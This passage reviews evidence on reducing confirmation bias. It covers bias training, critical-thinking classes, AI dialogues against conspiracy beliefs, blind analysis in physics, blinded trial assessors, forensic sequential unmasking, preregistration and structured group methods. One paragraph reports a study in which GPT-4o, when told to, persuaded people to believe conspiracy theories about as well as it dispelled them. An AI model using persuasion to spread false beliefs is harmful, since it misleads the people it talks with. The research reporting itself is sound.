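*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of training for students, with 10,941 participants. In the 41 trials whose results could be combined, training reduced bias by an average of 0.26 standard deviations compared with no training or some other activity. That would put a typical trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. The average covers many biases, including confirmation bias, but it may be a poor guide to any one of them because some of the others seemed especially hard to reduce.

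This is much smaller than the effects that Morewedge and colleagues reported, partly because they compared people with their own earlier scores, while the meta-analysis compared trained students with others. Even 0.26 may be too high, because every trial in the review either had a design that could have distorted its result or gave too little detail to rule this out, and trials that found no benefit may have gone unpublished. Most of the reviewed trials also tested students on the kind of task they had just learned.

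Korteling and colleagues looked only for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, or in a realistic setting unlike the training. They found 12, which reported 17 experiments, 10 of them on confirmation bias. Nearly all tested the same few games and videos. The games usually reduced confirmation bias for at least eight weeks, and in several experiments playing twice helped more than playing once. The videos were less effective, and in some experiments had no effect on confirmation bias.

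Only one of the twelve studies, the study of the racing case, tested whether training transferred to a realistic decision. Korteling and colleagues suspect that even there, the students may have learned only a narrow trick: looking for the option that would disprove a hypothesis whenever a problem presents one. Someone could learn this and still remember facts that fit their beliefs better than facts that don't, or explain away the ones that don't. Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence that training improves real-life decisions. This shortage of studies doesn't show that training fails, however. They also think that biases are built into the way the brain works, which would explain why training has limited effects.

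### A term of critical thinking

A single session may be too short. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway studied students who spent a term practising a few rules of reasoning. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who eats a chocolate bar, gets spots the next day and blames the chocolate. Students readily agreed that this proves very little, and committed to the rule that a correlation alone doesn't establish a cause. For the rest of the term they met harder cases, such as whether the death penalty deters crime. When they broke the rule, the teacher reminded them of the easy case they had judged correctly.

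The researchers compared 113 of these students with 284 in other philosophy courses. In one question, students read about a law that was followed by a 3% fall in crime, and rated from 1 to 7 how strong a reason this was to believe that the law had worked. The average rating in the critical-thinking class fell from 4.3 at the start of the term to 2.7 at the end, while in the other courses it stayed at about 4.6. The class also made students less likely to stick with a plan because of money already spent, to ignore better alternatives, or to look for a special cause when an extreme result was followed by an ordinary one. The effects on these four biases ranged from 0.9 to 2.0 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research.

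The students rated arguments that broke none of the rules only slightly lower than before, which suggests they had not become sceptical of everything. But the test at the end of the term repeated the questions from the start, with only one for each bias, and the students had chosen their own courses. The researchers asked new questions 16 months later and still found large differences, but only 94 people answered, and only 28 of them had taken the class.

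None of the questions measured confirmation bias. A student could learn that a fall in crime doesn't prove that a law worked, and then remember this only when reading about laws they dislike. To test this, researchers would have to give some students evidence for a conclusion they welcome and others the same evidence for one they don't. If the class made students equally strict with both, it would be a better remedy for confirmation bias than anything else in this section.

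### Answering a person's own evidence

Another approach is to correct a particular false belief rather than change people's general habits. People believe the same thing for different reasons, so a standard correction may answer an argument that never persuaded them. Conspiracy theories are a hard test of this approach because believers often know many details. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony et al., 2023) reviewed 25 studies and found that most of the methods did not work.

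In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Most then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model from OpenAI, instructed to use what they had written to change their minds. The others chatted with it about something unrelated. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

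This effect is large compared with those of earlier methods, but most people still thought their theory was more likely true than not. About a quarter of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale.

Later experiments help explain why the conversations work. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) varied the AI's instructions and found that it had little success when it had to persuade people without facts or evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert, so special trust in machines is unlikely to be the reason. These results fit the experiments on the death penalty, in which both sides moved towards the evidence they read.

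The same method can also spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and another group of colleagues had people discuss a theory they were unsure about with the AI model GPT-4o. The model raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to mislead.

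None of these experiments measured confirmation bias. Someone who gives up one conspiracy theory may judge the evidence for the next one just as badly. The method also works only if somebody knows which belief is wrong and has good evidence against it. Historians have plenty of evidence against the popular conspiracy theories, but an engineer with failing servers may be the first person to look into the problem.

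## Procedures that keep expectations away from the analysis

Controlling what people know while they do an analysis may be more reliable than training them to reason differently. Even an engineer who strongly suspects a new driver can't read the server logs in a way that blames it without knowing which servers have it.

### Hiding the answer in physics

Physicists may stop looking for mistakes once a result agrees with the value they expect, as Einstein and de Haas perhaps did. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman call this stopping bias and think it is probably the most common way physicists' expectations affect their measurements.

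In a *blind analysis*, a computer adds a secret number, called a hidden offset, to the result so that the analysts can't see how close they are to the expected answer. The analysts then correct mistakes, choose which data to keep and estimate the uncertainty. Once they are satisfied, they freeze these choices and remove the offset.

Suppose the engineer wants to know how many milliseconds the new driver adds to each request. The manufacturer says 12. The table shows what the engineer would see with and without a hidden offset of −7.3.

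| Stage of the analysis | Open analysis | Blind analysis |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 18.3 | 11.0 |
| After correcting a faulty clock | 14.2 | 6.9 |
| After removing duplicate requests | 12.3 | 5.0 |
| After restoring requests that a filter wrongly dropped | 15.3 | 8.0 |

In the open analysis, the engineer would be tempted to stop at 12.3 and might never find the faulty filter. In the blind analysis, 5.0 looks no better than 6.9, so the engineer keeps checking. Removing the offset from 8.0 gives the final answer, 15.3.

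The engineer can still see that the first two corrections lowered the figure, and might favour such corrections. Physicists on KTeV, an experiment with particles called kaons, dealt with this by having the computer choose at random whether to reverse the sign of the result as well. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, gives the formula, which amounts to

$$\text{number shown} = s \times \text{real result} + C$$

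where *s* is either 1 or −1, *C* is the offset, and both are secret. With *s* = −1 and *C* = 30, the engineer would see 11.7, 15.8, 17.7 and 14.7, and could not tell whether a correction had raised or lowered the real result. KTeV's physicists had to remove the reversal early to work out their uncertainties, but they kept the offset until a week before they announced the result.

Analysts can also bias a result by choosing which data to keep. In the 1960s, physicists reported that a particle called the A2 produced a split peak in their data, and many theorists tried to explain the split. According to *Blind Analyses*, a physics talk, the experimenters had thrown out whole runs in which the split did not appear. Their detector was so complicated that they could always find a reason to reject a run.

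Small biases in how analysts select data can add up to a false discovery. Klein and Roodman imagine an experiment with 2,500 events and ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90% of the events that reach it, leaving about 872. If analysts choose each rule so that it keeps 1% too many, about 91 extra events remain, roughly three times the usual chance variation. Klein and Roodman add that biasing ten rules this much would take some effort or some luck.

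*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that physicists do not use offsets to test whether an effect is significant. When they search for something rare, they can instead hide every event in the region where it should appear. They choose selection rules and estimate the background using the other events, and reveal the hidden events at the end.

### Does blind analysis work?

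Some evidence suggests that expectations have influenced measurements in particle physics. Klein and Roodman examined measurements of four quantities, comparing each measurement with the average published before it and with the value accepted in 2004. They added up the squared differences, measured in units of the stated uncertainty. The total would have been about 82 if the stated uncertainties accounted for the scatter around the accepted values. It was 250 for the accepted values and 131 for the earlier averages, so the measurements were closer to the earlier averages than to the better values that came later. Klein and Roodman acknowledge that undiscovered faults in shared methods could also explain this.

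None of this tests whether blind analysis works, which would require researchers to compare blind and open measurements of the same quantities. The main argument for blind analysis is that people can't adjust their analysis towards a result they can't see. That argument is strong for this one source of error, but blind analysis doesn't correct for a badly calibrated instrument.

Blind analysis can also delay a discovery. One physicist described a search for a rare decay of the pion, a subatomic particle. An earlier experiment had suggested that fewer than about one in a million pions decayed this way, so the team concentrated on removing background events. Then they heard that another laboratory had seen the decay at a rate of about one in 10,000. The signal was in their own data, and they could have found it on the first day. Letting analysts explore a small part of the data freely reduces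 this risk.

Physicists disagree about what to do if they find a mistake after the reveal. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, an analysis is fully blind only if the team accepts the result without changing any step. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong, and would allow corrections if the team reports which ones it made after the reveal. Their rule seems better, although a team that dislikes its answer will again look harder for mistakes. A group in Irvine, California, that tested Newton's law of gravity avoided the choice by publishing its original blind result and its later improvements separately.

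In 2015 the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other sciences to use blind analysis (Stanford News, 2015). The psychology article *Flexible Yet Fair* explains that this takes at least two people, one to disguise the data and one to analyse them. A colleague of the engineer could replace "new driver" and "old driver" in the logs with "A" and "B". This would take little work, but it would fail if the logs mentioned features that only one driver has.

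### Assessors who don't know the treatment

In a trial of a wound treatment, someone has to judge whether each patient's wound has healed. If this person knows who received the new treatment, their expectations may affect how they interpret a doubtful case. A *blinded assessor* judges the wounds without knowing who received it. Researchers have made many direct comparisons of blinded and unblinded assessors, but not of blind and non-blind analysis in physics.

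In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues analysed 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by an average of 36%, measured by odds ratios, though the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 57%. With a 36% exaggeration, if blinded assessors found that a treatment reduced the odds of failure by 20%, unblinded ones would find a reduction of about 49%.

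Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors did in the comparison groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups, which exaggerated the treatments' effects. In a typical trial, changing the judgements of about 3% of the patients would have removed the exaggeration, so an assessor could judge nearly every patient fairly and still distort the result.

By 2024 researchers had found 43 trials of this kind with usable data, and the average exaggeration was 29%.

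Other reviews have compared trials that used blinded assessors with different trials that did not, and several found little or no difference. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) prompted the largest debate. It found that estimated treatment effects did not differ on average between trials with and without blinded patients, healthcare providers or assessors. Two narrower studies had similar results. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* covered 858 trials and found that blinding assessors made no difference to estimates of a drug's harms, even for harms that were judged subjectively. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* covered 408 trials of dental and other oral treatments and found that effects were slightly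 exaggerated when assessors were not blinded, but the difference could be due to chance.

*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) presents both kinds of comparison together. The table shows its results for outcomes with two possible values, such as healed or not healed.

| Comparison | Studies combined | Average exaggeration by unblinded assessors | Plausible range |
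|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of assessor in the same trial | 3 | 14% | 8% to 19% |
| Different trials | 12 | 18% | 4% to 29% |
| Different trials, adjusted for other differences | 1 | None | 12% exaggeration to 22% understatement |

Trials with and without blinded assessors may also differ in their treatments, patients and general quality, which could create a false effect of blinding or hide a real one. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* lists such differences as one possible explanation of its result, along with the possibility that blinding matters less than people think. Comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial avoids most of this problem, because both judge the same patients. These comparisons are therefore better evidence of how knowing the treatment affects an assessor's judgement.

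But the trials that used both kinds of assessor mostly involved subjective outcomes, such as how well a patient could function. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found clear exaggeration in trials with subjective outcomes, but almost none when it compared trials that mixed subjective and objective ones. Blinding an assessor is unlikely to matter when the outcome is death, and probably matters most when the evidence is open to interpretation, as when the engineer has to decide whether an ambiguous timeout counts as a driver fault.

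Blinding costs money and makes a trial harder to run. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study in which 90% of orthopaedic trauma trials did not use blinded assessors. Blinding can also fail. They excluded trials in which assessors could identify the treated patients because X-rays showed a ceramic material that only those patients had received.

### Examining the trace before the suspect's sample

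Fingerprint examiners have to see the suspect's print to make a comparison, but they don't have to see it at the start. In *sequential unmasking*, examiners study the trace from the crime scene and record its features before they see the suspect's sample, and they learn other facts about the case only if they need them. Recording the trace first makes it harder to read features of the suspect's sample into an unclear trace, as the first FBI examiner did in the Mayfield case.

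By 2011, the FBI Laboratory required fingerprint examiners to finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at any known print, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI’s Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). If examiners later relied on a feature they had not marked, they had to mark it on a second photograph, so that anyone checking their work could see which features they had noticed only after the comparison.

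The laboratory changed several other rules:

- Examiners had to be as confident in their explanation of an apparent difference as they would have to be to declare a match. In complex cases they had to write the explanation down.
- Supervisors, not the first examiner, chose who would check a match.
- When an examiner reached a conclusion about only one print in a case, a second examiner had to check it without knowing the conclusion.
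- Examiners had to record every disagreement, even one they settled informally.

For blind checks, supervisors chose a checker from another team and gave them an unmarked photograph. They also sent out some prints that the first examiner had not matched, so that the checker could not assume a match. Examiners told the Inspector General that they couldn't guess the earlier conclusion. Every examiner interviewed had also been involved in at least a few disagreements, which had been extremely rare in the unit at the time of the Madrid error.

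The reforms left some gaps. Most checkers still knew they were reviewing a match, because the laboratory required blind checks only in certain cases. The Inspector General had recommended adding decoy prints, but the laboratory found that making them took too long. Examiners learned in training to be cautious about features they noticed late, but no rule specified how much less those features should count. The psychologist Itiel Dror, who ran many of the experiments on forensic examiners, argued against banning late changes to the analysis altogether.

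The Inspector General judged the reforms from manuals, training materials and interviews, which can't show whether the reforms reduced mistakes. A reduction would be hard to measure. The laboratory rechecked 174 matches it had made from computer searches before the reforms, each based on a single print, and confirmed them all. If errors are that rare, a laboratory would need a very large number of cases to detect an improvement. The recheck might also have missed some errors, since a similar print that misled one examiner can mislead another.

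Experiments offer better evidence for a related procedure, in which examiners compare the trace with a line-up of prints, only one of which is the suspect's. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* describes two experiments in which line-ups consistently reduced the influence of suggestive information and protected innocent suspects from false matches. If the line-up includes five other prints, and an examiner expects a match but doesn't know which print is the suspect's, only about one in six false matches will implicate the suspect. The rest will be obvious mistakes, because the other prints can't be from the crime scene. The participants in at least the first experiment were novices. Preparing line-ups takes time, but the second experiment suggested that a laboratory could save effort by using them only to check matches.

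### Committing to an analysis before seeing the data

Preregistration lets readers check whether researchers changed their plan after seeing the data, though it doesn't hide anything from the researchers themselves. Klein and Roodman mention an older problem in medicine, where a company could repeat a trial until it got the result it wanted and publish only that one. Major medical journals now require researchers to register a trial before it begins, so that there is a public record even of trials with unwelcome results.

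A preregistered plan helps only if it is detailed and somebody compares it with the published paper. In *Preregistration in Practice* (2023), Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they reported positive results about as often. The comparison was not randomised, so it can't show that preregistration has no effect, but it gives little reason to trust a paper just because it was preregistered.

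In a *registered report*, reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect the data, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided that the researchers follow the plan. This removes the incentive to find a significant result. It also prevents reviewers from judging a method more harshly because its results contradict their expectations.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The data supported 96% of the hypotheses in the ordinary papers and 44% of those in the registered reports.

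Researchers who submitted registered reports may have chosen riskier hypotheses, because they knew that a negative result would not stop them from publishing. Many were also repeating earlier studies, sometimes because they doubted the original findings. These differences could explain much of the gap, but they can't easily explain why 96% of the ordinary hypotheses were supported. If every study had a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, which is higher than in most psychology studies, only 90% of hypotheses would get support even if all of them were true. If half were true, and false ones passed the test 5% of the time, the figure would be 47.5%, close to the one for registered reports. Some negative results must be missing from the ordinary papers, or have become positive during the analysis. The comparison can't show how much of this was due to confirmation bias and how much to the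 wish to publish.

Researchers who plan an analysis in advance have to wait for reviewers before they can start, and they may discover that the plan doesn't suit the data. *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends blind analysis partly because it lets analysts adapt to surprises in the data while the outcome is still hidden. An engineer can't preregister an analysis of a crash before knowing that it happened, but can still write down what each explanation predicts before opening the next log.

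Neither preregistration nor a registered report guarantees a good test. Someone could preregister a plan to check whether the logs of crashed servers contain the predicted entry, and never check the servers that didn't crash. With a registered report, reviewers can at least object before the data are collected.

### Getting opponents to agree on a test

Some scientists think attachment to a theory is useful. *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* quotes a scientist involved in the Apollo moon landings who said that every idea needs someone to defend it, or it may be abandoned too soon. In an *adversarial collaboration*, scientists who disagree stay committed to their theories but design a study together. Before they see the data, they agree on what each side predicts and which results would count against its theory. They often ask a neutral person to settle arguments or collect the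 data.

In the 1980s, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had published conflicting results on whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. They designed four experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, and found that the conflict came largely from how each had presented goals that people had not helped to set. Erez had simply told people what to do, while Latham had explained the reasons and encouraged them. Both changed their original positions and accepted this explanation.

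Agreement is harder when a whole theory is being tested. In a collaboration published in 2025, supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on predictions that other laboratories then tested on 256 people. One theory predicted lasting synchronised activity at the back of the brain while people looked at a picture. The other predicted a burst of activity towards the front when the picture disappeared. Neither result appeared as predicted, but both groups kept their theories.

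The collaboration was still worthwhile, because others could compare the results with predictions that the supporters had approved. A supporter who later calls the test unfair has to explain why they agreed to it. But such projects can take years, and they work only if both sides are willing to take part. They also don't protect against an assumption that both sides share. For example, two engineers who disagree about which device driver caused a fault may both assume that the memory is fine and never test it.

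### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts often can't run an experiment or hide the facts from themselves. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, developed a method for them called the *analysis of competing hypotheses*. Analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. They check each piece of evidence against every explanation before moving to the next, which should stop them from collecting support for only one explanation. They then set aside evidence that fits every explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

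The engineer's table might look like this.

| Evidence | New driver | Faulty memory | Overheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logs show memory errors | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Servers with the old driver crash just as often | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| Crashes are as common when the room is cool | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Crashes began in the week of the update | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

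The table shows that the memory errors don't help to separate the explanations, although they had looked like evidence for the driver. Overheating has two marks against it and can probably be dropped. The driver and the memory have one each.

Counting the marks doesn't show how strong each piece of evidence is. Suppose the chance that servers with the old driver would crash just as often is 2% if the new driver is to blame and 80% if the memory is. That evidence favours the memory by 40 to 1. If the chance of the crashes beginning that week is 90% with a bad driver and 10% with bad memory, the timing favours the driver by only 9 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence make faulty memory over four times as likely, relative to the driver, as it was before, but the basic method would score them as a tie.

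Trials of the analysis of competing hypotheses have found little benefit. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem with a known answer. Those trained in the method did not follow all its steps. Evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and there were signs that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate. Martha Whitesmith (2019) also tested the method on an intelligence problem, and it did not significantly reduce the share of people who showed confirmation bias.

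One likely reason is that the person who favours an explanation also fills in the table. An engineer who suspects the new driver can decide that crashes on servers with the old driver "fit" after all, perhaps because those servers once ran the new one. The method may still help people notice an explanation they had left out, but these trials don't justify trusting a conclusion more because somebody used it. Having several people fill in the table separately, before they discuss it, would at least show which judgements depend on who makes them.

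### Appointed devil's advocates

A group can instead ask a member to argue against the favoured explanation. This *devil's advocate* is meant to bring up evidence and alternatives that the others would ignore. The procedure takes little effort and needs no special data, but everyone knows the advocate is playing a part.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared the effects of real disagreement and a devil's advocate, using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option at the start, and in others one disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option.

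Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found something similar in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). People who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who faced someone assigned to disagree. A sincere dissenter keeps pressing their own reasons, but an appointed one can stop once the job seems done, and the group may then feel that it has dealt with the objections. If anyone on the engineer's team really doubts that the driver is to blame, the manager would do better to ask that person to look for the evidence than to assign someone who agrees with everyone else.
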